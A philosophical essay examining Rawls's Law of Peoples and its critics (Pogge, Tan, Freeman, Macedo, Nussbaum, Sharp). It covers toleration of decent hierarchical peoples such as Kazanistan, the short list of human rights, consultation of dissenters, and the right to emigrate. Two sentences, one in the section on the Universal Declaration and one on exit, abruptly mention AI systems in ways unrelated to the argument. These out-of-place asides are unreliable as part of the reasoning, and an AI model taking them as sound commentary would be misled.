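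Jenkins replies that a global original position is not neutral either, because it represents everyone as free and equal in the liberal sense. She adds that Beitz's complaint would also apply to Rawls's domestic theory, which relies on an idea of reasonableness that he does not derive from the original position. She is right that every version has to start from something. But liberals already believe that persons are free and equal, while the equal standing of decent peoples is the point in dispute. Rawls therefore needs to give his liberal readers more of an argument for his international starting point than for his domestic one.

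### How much do the critics concede?

Neither Beitz nor Pogge rules out all toleration of non-liberal societies. In 1994 Pogge agreed with Rawls that a just world order can contain societies governed by a non-liberal conception of justice, and that a main demand on their domestic institutions is that they secure human rights. He also thought it too early to say how best to adapt the original position to an interdependent world, and wanted philosophers to work out both Rawls's two-level version and the global one.

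Pogge disagrees with Rawls about the rules that govern all societies together. He says that one neighbour can be a Catholic and another an atheist, but if one wants the United States to be organised like the Catholic Church and the other wants a liberal state, only one of them can have their way. Similarly, Algeria could be a religious state while the United States remained a liberal democracy, but the world as a whole cannot follow both the Koran and liberal principles. Pogge concludes that liberals should leave room for some non-liberal societies without making the shared rules less liberal to please them.

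It is unclear how much room this leaves for non-liberal societies. Pogge allows a religious state in Algeria only if it is "consistent with a just global order", and he says in the same article that committed liberals would want everyone in the world to have the full list of human rights. He complains that Rawls's list omits democratic political rights, freedom of speech and equal liberty of conscience. A country could have an official religion and still grant these rights. Denmark, for example, has an established church, and its citizens can vote and stand for parliament whatever their religion. But Kazanistan, the society Rawls imagined, would have to give up its religious test for high office. Pogge's concession therefore seems to cover some non-liberal societies but not Kazanistan.

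### Churches, universities and peoples

Rawls argues that equality can hold between collectives as well as between individuals, provided that the collectives are reasonable or decent and the relation is "appropriate for the case at hand" (p. 69). He supports this by comparing peoples to churches and universities, which a government may treat as equals although some are hierarchical.

But a government that consults the Catholic bishops does not treat their answer as every Catholic's, and a Catholic who disagrees can vote for a party that opposes the bishops' policy. A closer comparison would be a constitutional convention where churches sent the delegates and citizens had no other representatives. Catholics who disagreed with their bishops would then have no say over the country's basic rules. Liberals would object even if every church had the same number of seats.

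The second level of Rawls's theory resembles this convention, because the parties choose basic rules and individuals have no representatives of their own. Rawls can reply that the citizens of a liberal people had representatives at the first level, when the parties chose principles for their society. He cannot say the same for the members of a decent people, because he does not apply the first level to them.

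The comparison also does not answer Pogge's charge of incoherence. Pogge notes that Rawls's domestic theory gives associations no weight apart from the individuals who choose and identify with them. A liberal government may have good reasons to treat two churches equally, but on that theory the reasons must come from what the churches mean to citizens. If peoples were like churches in this respect, their claims would also depend on their members' interests.

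### Self-respect and shared institutions

In *A Poggean passport for fairness?*, Nili argues that Rawls's two theories are coherent if one reads *A Theory of Justice* with Rousseau in mind. As Nili understands him, Pogge applies Rawls's principles of justice to any largely self-contained system in which people make competing claims to scarce goods, and therefore to the world economy. Nili puts more emphasis on self-respect, which Rawls calls "perhaps the most important primary good". Rawls says that in a just society people's self-respect rests on the public affirmation of their basic rights and liberties, not on their share of income.

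On Nili's reading, a society's sovereign institutions provide this affirmation. They claim to act in their members' name, demand their obedience, and shape how they see themselves and one another. Rawls's full principles of justice therefore apply among people who share such institutions, and Nili sees no need to extend them to the world economy. On this reading, Rawls could represent peoples at the second level and still care ultimately about individuals, because individuals need a political community of their own. Freeman (2006) similarly defends Rawls's view that political justice is grounded in social cooperation in *The law of peoples, social cooperation, human rights, and distributive justice*.

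Nili also thinks Pogge goes too far in claiming that individual interests do not count at all in the international theory. Rawls requires well-ordered societies to secure human rights, including the means of subsistence, and to give their members some voice in politics. Nili is right about these requirements, but they mainly set a minimum. When two rules both meet it, Rawls's representatives have no reason to prefer the one that would make individuals better off. Pogge's complaint is about interests above the minimum, so Rawls's protection of subsistence does not answer it.

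Nili's reading explains why Rawls might reject an egalitarian principle for the world economy better than it explains why decent peoples should have equal standing. In the passage on Rousseau that Nili quotes, Rawls says people need a society in which "our equal status is accepted and made secure". Kazanistan's law publicly gives Christians an unequal status. Nili acknowledges that a decent people does not affirm its members' self-respect in a fully just way, but thinks consultation preserves a crucial part of it. A Christian might value being consulted and still feel humiliated by a law that bars her from ever being a judge. If self-respect is the most important primary good, her representative in a global original position would have strong reason to demand equal citizenship.

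Nili argues only that the domestic theory can be read in this way, and he believes that *The Law of Peoples* fails as a guide to the actual world. His reading weakens the charge of incoherence, but it does not show that a decent people gives its members what they are owed.

### Can representing peoples protect persons?

Jenkins goes further and claims that Rawls's approach may protect individuals better than a cosmopolitan one. She argues first that critics exaggerate the conflict between persons and peoples. A decent people can take part in the second original position only if it secures its members' human rights and political freedoms, so its legitimate interests are by definition based on those of its members.

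This argument seems too quick. Rawls's definition requires a decent people to protect some of its members' interests, but it lets the society's common good idea of justice decide what many of their other interests are. Muslims and Christians in Kazanistan both have an interest in avoiding slavery, and the government protects it. They may disagree about whether Christians have an interest in becoming judges, and there the official doctrine prevails.

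Jenkins's other argument is that a global original position may not suit people who do not think of themselves as liberal citizens. It represents everyone as free and equal and hides their comprehensive doctrines, but these people understand their duties through a shared religion and want their government to reflect it. By representing peoples, Rawls protects such people from foreign governments that would make them more liberal, and leaves them room to develop their own principles of justice.

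This is a serious objection to the global original position, because the devout Muslim who prefers a religious state is a person too. But her preference is partly about how the state should treat other people. Equal liberties would let her practise her religion and try to convert others, but would not let her government reserve power for its followers. Rawls's approach protects her from foreign pressure, but it gives the Christian less protection from his own government than equal liberties would. Jenkins has shown that someone loses under either approach, but not that the Muslim loses more than the Christian.

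The argument is more persuasive if nearly everyone in a decent society supports its institutions. Jenkins finds such support in Rawls's description of Kazanistan, an imaginary country. Pogge says that poor women and rural labourers in the developing world rarely endorse their rulers' hierarchical values on reflection, though he gives no evidence. Surveys could help settle this, but people may support their institutions because they have had little chance to consider alternatives. Jenkins sees only a fine line between Rawls's "moral learning" and indoctrination, and admits that a person may be oppressed without believing it. She also worries that Rawls's model may give self-determination only to the members who hold power.

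Much of the protection that Jenkins has in mind is protection from coercion, but a global original position need not lead to coercion. Rawls thinks that such a position would commit liberal peoples to gradually making every society liberal (p. 82). Jenkins quotes Beitz's reply to the related argument that political realism requires Rawls to start from peoples. Beitz distinguishes the standards for judging institutions from decisions about how to reform them. He says one can judge international rules by their effects on individuals and still accept that the world will remain divided into separate societies. For example, a liberal government could believe that Kazanistan's Christians have a right to hold high office and still refuse to impose sanctions, because sanctions would harm them or provoke a war. Representing persons would determine what Kazanistan's members are owed, but the government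 would still have to decide what it may do to secure it.

In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Maffettone gives another reason why liberal peoples' representatives need not demand liberal rights for individuals. The representatives know that their societies are liberal and that their citizens already have these rights. Writing the same rights into international principles would duplicate them and reduce each people's control over its own affairs. This argument works well for citizens of liberal societies, but the Christian in Kazanistan has no equal right to hold office, so an international principle granting her one would not be a duplicate. Rawls says that a liberal people tries to assure reasonable justice "for all its citizens and for all peoples" (p. 29). Its representatives therefore have some reason to ask what other governments owe the Christian,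 even though they do not represent her.

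## Would liberal peoples accept so short a list of human rights?

One objection to Rawls accepts his starting point, where representatives act for peoples rather than persons and only liberal peoples take part. It therefore doesn't need a global original position. The sixth principle these peoples adopt requires peoples to honour human rights. Their own constitutions guarantee free speech and an equal vote, so why would they agree to a list of human rights that contains neither? Beitz (2000) suspects that Rawls and the cosmopolitans disagree more about the content of human rights than Rawls suggests.

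Rawls's procedure allows for this question because the representatives debate how to interpret the eight principles, so they have to decide which human rights the sixth principle covers.

### The list and the Universal Declaration

Rawls's list of human rights includes more than the four he names in his account of decency. In a footnote, he sorts the articles of the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights (p. 80, note 23).

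| Articles | What they cover | Where Rawls puts them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The freedom and equality of all human beings | A liberal aspiration |
| 3–18 | Life, slavery, torture, fair trials, privacy, movement, asylum, nationality, marriage, property, religion | Human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation" |
| 19–21 | Expression and information; assembly and association; political participation | Outside human rights proper, without comment |
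| 22, 23 | Social security; equal pay for equal work | Rights that seem to presuppose particular institutions |

He adds the rights that follow obviously from human rights proper, such as those in the conventions on genocide and apartheid.

The range ends just before Article 19, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. Omitting that freedom matters for AI systems because people use them to find things out. Article 21, also outside the range, gives everyone a vote and equal access to public service in their country. Rawls could hardly have included it and still called Kazanistan decent, since Kazanistan denies non-Muslims its higher offices.

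Rawls does count Article 16, which gives men and women equal rights during marriage and at divorce and lets them marry whatever their religion. Some religious legal systems make divorce easier for husbands than for wives, or forbid women to marry outside the faith. Rawls does not say whether he means the article as written. If he does, a decent people must reform such laws, which goes well beyond treating similar cases similarly. If "questions of interpretation" allow a government to ignore the word "equal", the article protects little more than a right to marry on whatever terms local law sets. Article 18 raises a similar problem because it grants everyone the same religious freedom, while Rawls lets a decent people grant some members more than others.

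Readers of Rawls also disagree about free speech. In *Rawls*, Freeman includes "some degree" of free expression among the human rights, whereas Pogge took Rawls's 1993 essay to exclude it. Rawls's book requires a decent government to listen to dissent, but as part of the consultation hierarchy. If a ruler silenced all critics, his country would no longer count as a decent people, but he might not have violated any human right on the list Rawls gives in his account of decency.

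### Pogge's question

Pogge argued in 1994 that Rawls's list suited neither hierarchical nor liberal peoples. Hierarchical societies might be able to honour the rights on it, but that does not show they would choose to be bound by them. He also found it "quite unclear" why the delegates of liberal societies would not want more.

Rawls has a fairly good answer about hierarchical societies. In the 1993 essay he claimed that respect for human rights follows from a legal system that its own people consider legitimate, which is open to doubt. The book makes such respect part of the definition of a decent people, and the representatives of such peoples aim to protect these rights (p. 69). Pogge's question about liberal delegates is harder to answer. Tan points out that if those delegates wrote their own rights into the sixth principle, decent peoples, like outlaw states, would fail to qualify because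 they could not live up to the Law of Peoples.

Pogge doubts that liberal and hierarchical delegates, deliberating separately, would happen to arrive at the same list, since they start from such different values. Alternatively, the liberal delegates may shorten their list so that hierarchical societies can accept it. Pogge considers this nobler than bargaining but oddly one-sided. Both sides would give something up in a bargain, but here only the liberals do, while the hierarchical delegates get the law they like best.

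### Who has to prove what?

Rawls does not address Pogge's question directly in the book, but Tan finds an answer in Rawls's remark that nobody can know in advance that non-liberal societies deserve sanctions (p. 60). Rawls makes the same point against the global original position (p. 83) and adds that denying respect to a people requires strong reasons (p. 61). Those who would exclude decent peoples therefore bear the burden of proof.

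Tan applies this to the liberal delegates. They know that non-liberal societies exist, and they worry that a longer list would disrespect the decent ones. Because they are reasonable, they keep to the short list.

This reasoning is open to the charge of circularity that Beitz and Tan bring against Rawls. A delegate who leaves out the right to vote because it would exclude societies that deserve toleration has already decided which societies deserve it. The 1993 essay supports this charge, because on its second page, before describing any representatives, Rawls says that a law requiring all regimes to be liberal would fail to express liberalism's principle of toleration.

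A defender could reply that Rawls's method allows this. He judges the whole procedure by whether people can endorse its outcome on due reflection (p. 86), so liberals who are already confident that decent peoples deserve respect may design the procedure accordingly. But Pogge and Tan lack that confidence, so the delegates' agreement would then give them no new reason to accept the short list.

The burden-of-proof argument also moves too quickly from the length of the list to sanctions. Rawls gives human rights three roles (p. 80). A society must honour them to be decent, honouring them protects it from justified intervention, and they limit the pluralism among peoples. Because a single list has all three roles, adding the right to vote would remove that protection from every undemocratic country, which is a good reason for caution.

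The delegates could avoid the problem by using a short list to decide when intervention is permissible and a longer one to decide who is a member in good standing. Rawls already has two such thresholds, since a benevolent absolutism can be safe from intervention without being a member. He makes consultation a condition of membership but doesn't treat its absence as a ground for war, and the delegates could treat an equal vote the same way. Tan proposes a roughly similar two-part standard.

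### Freeman's trustees

Freeman defends the short list without assuming that liberals should tolerate decent peoples. In *Rawls* he compares the representatives to trustees or legal guardians, who must consider only the interests of the people they act for. A liberal people's fundamental interest is to keep its own institutions just. Its trustee will want foreign governments to be at least decent because, as Tan reports the argument, even a regime that abuses only its own citizens is a potential threat to world peace. But decent peoples follow the Law of Peoples and threaten no one, so the trustee gains nothing by demanding that they hold elections. Freeman grants that liberal citizens care directly about justice in other countries, but their trustee has no instructions to pursue it.

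Freeman also denies that the short list is a compromise, because liberal peoples would adopt the same eight principles in a world where every society was liberal and they had nobody to compromise with. But the human rights principle would have no effect in that world, and Rawls himself calls it "superfluous" among well-ordered peoples (p. 37). Liberal peoples would satisfy a list that included the right to vote just as easily, so their acceptance of the short list there does not show that they prefer it.

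Liberal peoples might prefer a short list if a longer one reduced their self-government, and on Maffettone's argument in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* it would. The loss is real, but many liberal states have accepted it. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, and its first protocol requires free elections, although most of the states that signed them already guaranteed both. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners. British governments resisted the ruling for more than a decade, but Britain remained a party to the Convention.

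The comparison with trustees has another weakness. In the domestic original position, the parties also ignore one another's interests, yet they protect everyone, because any of them might represent the worst-placed person in society. A liberal people's trustee knows that her people is liberal, so she never has to consider that its members might live under Kazanistan's laws.

A concern for safety also does not fully explain the rights that Rawls does include. He counts a small, weak state that keeps a minority in slavery as an outlaw, even if it is no danger to its neighbours, and calls the question of interfering with it serious (p. 81, note 26). A trustee who thought only about her own people's security would have little reason to care. Rawls gives liberal peoples another motive, saying that "their concern for human rights" leads them to limit a state's power over its own population (p.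 42). But if they have that concern, Freeman needs to explain why it does not extend to voting and free speech.

Freeman's explanation builds on Rawls's view that social cooperation of any kind requires human rights. People without a vote, unlike slaves and victims of torture or starvation, can still cooperate and pursue a good of their own. People need liberal rights to develop their moral powers fully, but human rights are enough to develop them at the most basic level. Freeman thinks denying people the vote is a serious injustice, though less egregious than slavery.

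This is a principled way to draw the line, and it fits the four rights in Rawls's account of decency, but it fits the footnote less well. People can cooperate in a society that refuses asylum to foreigners or gives husbands more rights than wives, yet Rawls counts Articles 14 and 16 among human rights proper. Ranking injustices by gravity also helps more with deciding when to intervene than with deciding which societies should be members in good standing. Liberal peoples could agree that slavery is worse than disenfranchisement and still refuse membership to societies that practice either.

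### Would a trustee want democracy anyway?

Even a trustee with Freeman's instructions might ask for a longer list if decency turned out to depend on democracy. Some writers maintain that only democratic and liberal rights prevent violations of the rights on Rawls's short list. Rawls does not argue against this claim and says it may be true (p. 75, note 16). He adds that if history and social theory showed that hierarchical regimes are always or nearly always oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made" (p. 79). A trustee who wanted foreign governments to stop torturing prisoners would then also want them to allow newspapers that report torture and elections that remove the officials responsible.

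Rawls replies that his question is conceptual: whether one can imagine a decent hierarchical society, and whether liberals should tolerate it if it existed. Kazanistan, his imagined example, respects human rights because he stipulates that it does. But the representatives also know general facts about politics. If these included a long record of hierarchical governments breaking their promises to respect human rights, the representatives would have reason to require democratic safeguards, even if they didn't value equal citizenship for its own sake.

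A similar argument applies to peace. Rawls says that constitutional democracies do not go to war with one another because of their internal structure (p. 8), and partly because they have no state religion to spread (p. 47). Kazanistan has a state religion, and it is peaceful partly because of its theologians. Rawls can answer that a society with aggressive aims is not decent, and that a people without an elected government may still be satisfied with what it has. A cautious trustee might still prefer a neighbour whose constitution gives it no religious cause to defend over one whose restraint depends on how its clergy read scripture.

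These arguments need historical evidence that neither Rawls nor Tan supplies. Tan instead grants Freeman that the self-interest of liberal peoples may not require a world of liberal peoples, but he denies that peoples should be the parties at all. He thus returns to the global original position and stops relying on the claim that Rawls's own procedure produces a longer list.

The dispute is therefore about the representatives' instructions. Rawls and Freeman must defend the premise that trustees concerned only with justice in their own societies can decide which rights international rules should guarantee to everyone else. Tan must defend the claim that a liberal theory must give each individual a representative, even in societies whose members do not think of themselves as free and equal citizens. Pogge's 1994 argument allows a position between them, in which peoples keep their representatives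 but liberal peoples tell theirs to care about individuals abroad. He notes that some versions of liberalism already extend their concern for equality to all human beings. To defeat the short list this way, he would have to show that every liberal people should give these instructions, including one that believes its duties of equal citizenship end at its borders.

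## Can dissenters in a decent society be heard, or leave?

Some members of a decent society will want more than its institutions give them. Rawls holds that they must be allowed to object and that their government must answer. If they cannot accept the answer, they may emigrate. Tan argues that neither protection is adequate. He says that tolerating a decent people "lets down dissenting individual members", who want to be free and equal citizens but whose state prevents it.

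Tan's complaint concerns people who already want equal standing. He does not demand that everyone think of themselves as free and equal, but he expects every society, however well run, to contain some people who want equal standing, because disagreement about how to live is why societies need principles of justice. If nobody in a hierarchical society objected openly, he would suspect that religious or political indoctrination had stifled dissent. This makes his view hard to refute, because both protest and silence seem to count against the society. But he treats silence only as a reason to investigate, and he would be equally suspicious of a liberal society without dissent.

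Dissenters could still receive private help from abroad. A Canadian foundation could offer to pay for a newspaper run by women in Kazanistan, though nothing on Rawls's list of human rights clearly obliges Kazanistan to let them print it. Tan replies that private help is irrelevant because the dispute is over the rules of international society, under which Kazanistan's government would already count as a member in good standing.

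### Complaining through the head of the household

Tan imagines a decent society in which women may question their subordinate political position, but only through representatives such as male heads of households, religious leaders or tribal leaders. In a 2005 footnote, he suggests Saudi Arabia as an example. He finds it paradoxical to call this arrangement adequate provision for dissent, because the hierarchy the women dispute also controls how they may dispute it.

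Suppose a woman in this society believes women should sit in its assembly. She first has to persuade the head of her household, who would lose some of his authority if she succeeded. If he agrees to raise the matter, he may present it as a request for kinder treatment. The officials reply to him, and she can protest again only through him. The officials also judge her complaint by the society's common good idea of justice, which may itself reserve political office for men.

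Rawls requires officials to answer a protest on its merits (p. 61), and to answer again if the dissenter renews it, but these duties help only if the complaint reaches the officials. If the head of a household changes a woman's complaint or never passes it on, officials can do everything Rawls asks and she will still have no answer.

Rawls knows that rulers can consult people for bad reasons. He notes that in Islamic political institutions the purpose was often to obtain a commitment of loyalty to the Caliph, or sometimes to find out how strong the opposition was (p. 72, note 12). Much depends, then, on who sits in the representative bodies, and his text is uneven on this. An all-male tribal council could meet Kazanistan's guideline that a body include some of the group's own members, since the men belong to the tribe. He suggests drawing a majority of a body from the oppressed only where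 abuse has violated their human rights, and exclusion from political office does not violate any right on his list of human rights.

Rawls is much firmer in a later discussion of aid to burdened societies, where he says that any group representing women's fundamental interests "must include a majority of women", and that all decent peoples share this requirement (p. 110). He adds that a religion cannot defend its subjection of women by claiming that it needs this to survive (p. 111). When he explains why migration would decline in a world of liberal and decent peoples, he also seems to assume that women there would have "equal political participation with men" (p. 9).

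Under the later rule, the society in Tan's example is not decent, because only men speak for its women. Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, also takes decency to require that women be able to express their own interests. The section Rawls cites for the rule does not contain it, which weakens the textual support. Still, Rawls's defenders have good reason to adopt the rule, because without it they have no convincing answer to Tan's example.

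### What a women's council would leave out

Suppose Kazanistan sets up a women's council in which most of the members are women. If the rulers appoint women who approve of the existing order, the council meets the rule on who must form its majority, but a woman who wants to change that order is no better off. Electing the members would help, but she might still lose if most women preferred gradual change or none. If she is Christian, she might lose in both the women's council and the Christian one. In a liberal democracy she could lose too, but she could vote, publish and stand for office without first winning over a group to which the law has assigned her.

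A council would also have to dissent within the limits of the common good idea of justice. A woman can argue that excluding women from the assembly conflicts with her society's own commitments, and in Kazanistan the judges accepted an argument of this kind about women's rights. But she has no comparable right to argue that those commitments are mistaken. Rawls expects dissent to change the common good idea gradually (p. 61), so the limits may widen. Still, reformers who can find support in the official tradition have a large advantage over those who reject it.

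A defender of Rawls could reply that people who want to change a political system usually have to work through it. In 1893 New Zealand's parliament, elected only by men and open only to men, gave women the vote. The women had therefore succeeded through the system they were challenging. However, tens of thousands of them had signed petitions in their own names, and they could also hold public meetings and write to newspapers, which let them put pressure on politicians who would have preferred not to listen.

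This suggests that Tan's paradox is less of a problem than restrictions on organising. Dissenters can sometimes reform an institution from within, but they need ways to organise outside it. Rawls leaves freedom of expression, assembly and association out of human rights proper, so a society might still count as decent while confining most political dissent to the consultation hierarchy. A women's council would then be the only place where women could legally campaign, and the government would control its procedures.

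### Minorities and the accident of independence

Allen Buchanan complains, in a passage that Macedo quotes, that Rawls "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". Buchanan (2000) argues in *Rawls's Law of Peoples: Rules for a Vanished Westphalian World* that the populations of states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that Rawls offers no principles for conflicts between groups within a state. A people is supposed to have common sympathies. If the inhabitants of one region speak their own language and do not want to be governed from the capital, it is unclear whether the state's representative speaks for them.

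Rawls avoids this problem in Kazanistan by imagining that its minorities are loyal. If its rulers are right that people stay loyal unless they are treated unfairly, a minority that stays disaffected for decades is evidence of unfair treatment. But Rawls gives other peoples no principle for responding to that evidence unless the government has violated human rights.

Martha Nussbaum makes a related criticism with women in mind in "Women and the Law of Peoples" (2002). Macedo quotes her as saying that Rawls allows some groups great power over individuals when those groups are concentrated and strong enough to form an independent state. She says he gives no reason for treating a group differently once it "manages to form a state".

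If a province of a liberal federation, where one religion predominates, reserved its government offices for men, the federal courts would strike down the law. If the province then became independent, kept the law and met Rawls's criteria of decency, liberal peoples would have to recognise it as an equal, although it would be treating the same women in the same way. Nussbaum thinks we can justify the same basic entitlements for people in every society, but treats how to implement them as a separate matter.

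A defender of Rawls has to explain why independence makes such a difference. After independence, the women can no longer appeal to a federal court, and they need a foreign government's permission to move to another province. So liberal peoples would owe the women's rulers the most respect just when the women have the fewest ways to escape those rulers' decisions.

### What it costs to leave a country

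Liberals tolerate illiberal associations at home partly because their members can leave. A woman can leave a church, or switch from one AI system to another, and remain a citizen with the same legal rights. Tan notes that it is debatable whether freedom to leave protects people well enough even at home. He grants that it does, but argues that the same reasoning does not extend to countries.

Emigration often means leaving family and friends and learning to live in another language. Tan points out that Rawls himself, in *Political Liberalism*, calls leaving one's society "a grave step" because people understand themselves and their aims through its language and culture. Many people have emigrated, but Tan asks whether it is just to expect this of them. Emigration would be a poor remedy for the Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be a judge, because escaping the rule that bars her would mean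 leaving the country whose law she knows and perhaps spending years qualifying in another.

A decent society has to help people emigrate, and Rawls adds that for religious minorities the right "should not be merely formal" (p. 74, note 15). Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, describes what this help might include. A government can guarantee emigrants a right to return, so that they do not lose touch with their families for good. It can help them get visas and pay for the move, and it can offer language courses and job training. These measures would let people emigrate who could not otherwise afford to, but they would not remove the personal losses that Tan describes, since a government cannot compensate someone for living far from her parents.

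### Does a right to leave need a right to enter?

Even someone willing to bear these losses needs a country that will admit her. Tan calls the right to emigrate "hollow" without a right to immigrate somewhere else. No larger political community protects someone who has left her state.

Rawls does not oblige any people to admit a dissenter who leaves. He holds that a people is responsible for its territory and the size of its population, and that it cannot make up for neglecting either by migrating into another people's territory without consent (p. 8). As Tan notes, Rawls also allows peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration, partly to protect their political culture and constitutional principles.

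Rawls anticipates the objection that a right to leave is pointless without a right to be admitted elsewhere (p. 74, note 15). He replies that many rights are pointless in that sense, including the rights to marry, to invite people into one's house and even to make a promise, since it "takes two to make good on these rights."

He is correct that a right can have value even if nobody else has to cooperate. The right to marry stops a government from keeping two willing people apart, though nobody has to accept a proposal. Similarly, the right to emigrate stops a government from holding people whom another country would take. East Germans in the 1960s lacked this right. West Germany would accept them as citizens, but the East German government had built a wall to keep them in.

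The comparison with marriage works less well as a defence of toleration. Rawls says emigration is essential in view of "the possible inequality of religious freedom" (p. 74), whereas nobody offers the right to marry as a remedy for unequal treatment. A Christian who cannot find another country to move to remains subject to the unequal law.

Divorce is a closer parallel, and Sharp uses it to show why being able to leave matters. A wife with a domineering husband is in a much worse position if the law forbids divorce than if she can leave him with little difficulty. But a wife can divorce without finding another husband, while an emigrant needs another country to admit her, because states control almost all habitable land. If they all refuse, she has to stay.

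Sharp argues that states which turn emigrants away share responsibility for the inequality those people endure. He compares them to slave catchers in the United States, who made slaveholders' power harder to escape by returning people who had fled. The comparison seems too harsh for a country that declines to admit a lawyer from Kazanistan, where nobody is a slave. Sharp acknowledges that it may be controversial to say these states help constitute the inequality, but he thinks it is enough that they knowingly help to maintain it. This weaker claim is plausible, since a government has more power over people who have nowhere else to go.

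Sharp concludes from this argument that states have a collective duty to ensure that everyone has at least one decent place to go, and that they should share the burden fairly. Sharp does not conclude that emigrants may enter whichever country they choose. Lenard (2015), in *Exit and the duty to admit*, also criticises the usual convention that citizens may leave their state but no particular state has to admit them. She argues that it has caused injustice and still does.

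Rawls could accept a duty like Sharp's without giving up his theory. The representatives of peoples already agree on guidelines for cooperative organisations (p. 115), and they could add a scheme for admitting people who want to leave. But liberal peoples would probably have to admit most of the dissenters whose governments they had agreed to tolerate. A Muslim who disliked living under a Christian establishment might be content in Kazanistan, but a woman who objected to hierarchy itself would gain little by moving to another hierarchical society and would need a liberal country.

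### Why the dissenters would not be refugees

Existing refugee law would not help most of these people. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects those with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion. Tan points out that members of an ideal decent society would not qualify, even if they objected to their lack of liberty. By Rawls's definition, such a society persecutes no religion (p. 74). A Christian who cannot become a judge in Kazanistan faces discrimination, but that alone would not normally be persecution. Nor would barring a woman from the assembly, as long as nobody punishes her for complaining.

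Tan adds that granting these people refugee status would imply that their state had treated them unjustly, which he thinks Rawls cannot accept. This is not quite right, because Rawls says that a decent society does not treat its members justly as free and equal citizens (p. 83). He denies only that it violates their human rights. A liberal country could therefore admit them as ordinary immigrants without accusing their government of persecution. But it could also refuse them, whereas Rawls counts asylum from persecution among human rights proper.

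Sharp's account of the right to emigrate explains why these people still have a serious claim to leave. He argues that if the right existed only to protect people whose basic rights were in danger, Norwegians would not have it, yet it would clearly be wrong for Norway to lock its citizens in. He thinks people also have a claim to escape relations in which others rank above them, and that this claim grows stronger as their position gets worse. On this view, Kazanistan's Christians have a stronger claim to leave than Norwegians do, but a weaker one than people fleeing for their lives.

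Rawls says little about immigration because he expects its main causes to disappear in a world of liberal and decent peoples (pp. 8–9). The causes he mentions are persecution, political oppression, famine and population pressure. He leaves out unequal religious freedom, which led him to require a right to emigrate. A decent society may keep that inequality indefinitely, so some of its members would probably still want to leave.

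Their departure would also affect those who stayed. Sharp argues that the threat of leaving gives people bargaining power, and a government that feared losing its Christian doctors might listen to them more carefully. He acknowledges that wealthy people can move more easily, so governments should pay for poorer people to leave too. He also cites Pfaff and Kim, who found that protest tends to fall as emigration rises, and Karadja and Prawitz, whose work suggests that emigration can have egalitarian benefits. Rawls's consultation hierarchy depends on dissenters who keep renewing their protests. If the most determined dissenters emigrated, officials would have fewer objections to answer and might mistake the drop in protest for agreement.

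## Does respect for self-government justify the toleration?

Dissenters suffer much of the harm that toleration permits, and Rawls concedes that the resulting world would not be fully just by liberal principles (p. 62). He grants that some readers will want strong reasons for permitting this injustice, and he believes he has them. The most important is that peoples should maintain respect for one another. Later defenders, including Macedo, rely more on a people's right to govern itself.

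### Respect, reform and belonging

Rawls thinks that if liberal governments refused to accept Kazanistan as an equal member of the Society of Peoples, they might wound the self-respect of its people, as a whole and as individuals, and cause great bitterness (p. 61). Kazanistan's rulers honour human rights, consult every group and answer dissenters, so liberals could not cite the usual grounds for excluding a country. Rawls describes peoples as taking a proper pride in their history and achievements and asking others for due respect (p. 62).

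Resentment alone does little to show that criticism is unjustified. Slaveholders in the American South resented the abolitionists, but this gave the abolitionists no reason to stop criticising them. Rawls therefore has to show that decent institutions deserve respect. He rules out sanctions partly because of the danger of making mistakes abroad, but also because he thinks a decent society has features that merit respect in themselves (pp. 83–84). His appeal to the feelings of individual members is less secure, because those feelings may conflict. A Muslim official in Kazanistan might feel insulted if liberal peoples withheld recognition, while a Christian who wanted to be a judge might feel insulted if they granted it.

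Rawls also argues that decent societies can reform themselves. He thinks recognition encourages gradual change and that withholding respect might stifle it. He says liberals who share his belief that liberal democracy is superior should trust that a decent society may come to see its advantages (pp. 61–62). His argument relies heavily on the prediction that respect encourages reform, because he claims that the merits of a respectful climate "in encouraging reforms in a liberal direction" override the lack of liberal justice in decent societies (p. 62). If the prediction were wrong, he could still value respect for its own sake, but he would have less to weigh against the injustice.

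Rawls's remaining reason is that it is good for people to be attached to their culture and to take part in its public life (p. 61). He believes some cultures are also good in themselves, but his argument doesn't rely on this, so even a critic who cares only about individuals can accept it. The argument explains why Kazanistan's members would lose something if foreigners wrote their constitution. But the Christian who wants to be a judge also values her country's public life, and the law keeps her out of an important part of it. Her interest in taking part is a reason both to protect Kazanistan from foreign rule and to let her become a judge.

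### Self-government and consultation

People sometimes defend Rawls by arguing that principles for the whole world have to demand less than principles for one society, because the world contains more religions and cultures. Macedo rejects this defence because it lets mere disagreement settle what justice requires. The defence also suits authoritarian rulers who claim to speak for their culture. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, argued that Asian societies value community and family more, and free expression less, than Western ones do. Macedo quotes the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who answered that if Asians really have such values, one can trust them to use their rights accordingly.

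Macedo appeals to the moral importance of collective self-government rather than to diversity. Members of a political community make binding laws for one another, tax and punish one another, and may conscript young adults to fight and die for the rest. Because they have so much control over each other, they take on responsibilities they do not have towards foreigners. Americans, he says, take responsibility for Mississippi in a way that they do not for Ontario. This is his reply to Nussbaum, who saw no reason to treat a group differently once it had formed a state.

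The reply explains why states matter, but it does not yet support Rawls's position. Because a state can imprison and conscript people, it has more to justify to them than a church does, and liberals usually conclude that each of them should have a share in running it. Macedo partly accepts this conclusion. He thinks a people earns full respect only if its members, "all of them", rule over themselves. Its institutions must give a voice to dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged, and those in power must genuinely respond. If such a society still goes wrong, he says, the mistake is "theirs to make", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum.

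These conditions exclude some societies that a lenient reading of Rawls would admit, including Tan's imagined society where women can complain only through men. Macedo thinks Kazanistan meets them, despite its religious test for high office.

That verdict is hard to reconcile with self-government. Kazanistan's rulers make the final decision, and no group can veto it. A company whose directors consult the staff and answer their complaints may be a good employer, but the staff do not run it. If consultation is enough for Macedo, "self-government" is the wrong name for what he respects. If self-government requires a share in control, Kazanistan's Christians have too little of it, and few societies other than democracies will qualify. The phrase "theirs to make" has a similar problem, because the Muslims who keep the religious test make the mistake and the Christians are harmed by it.

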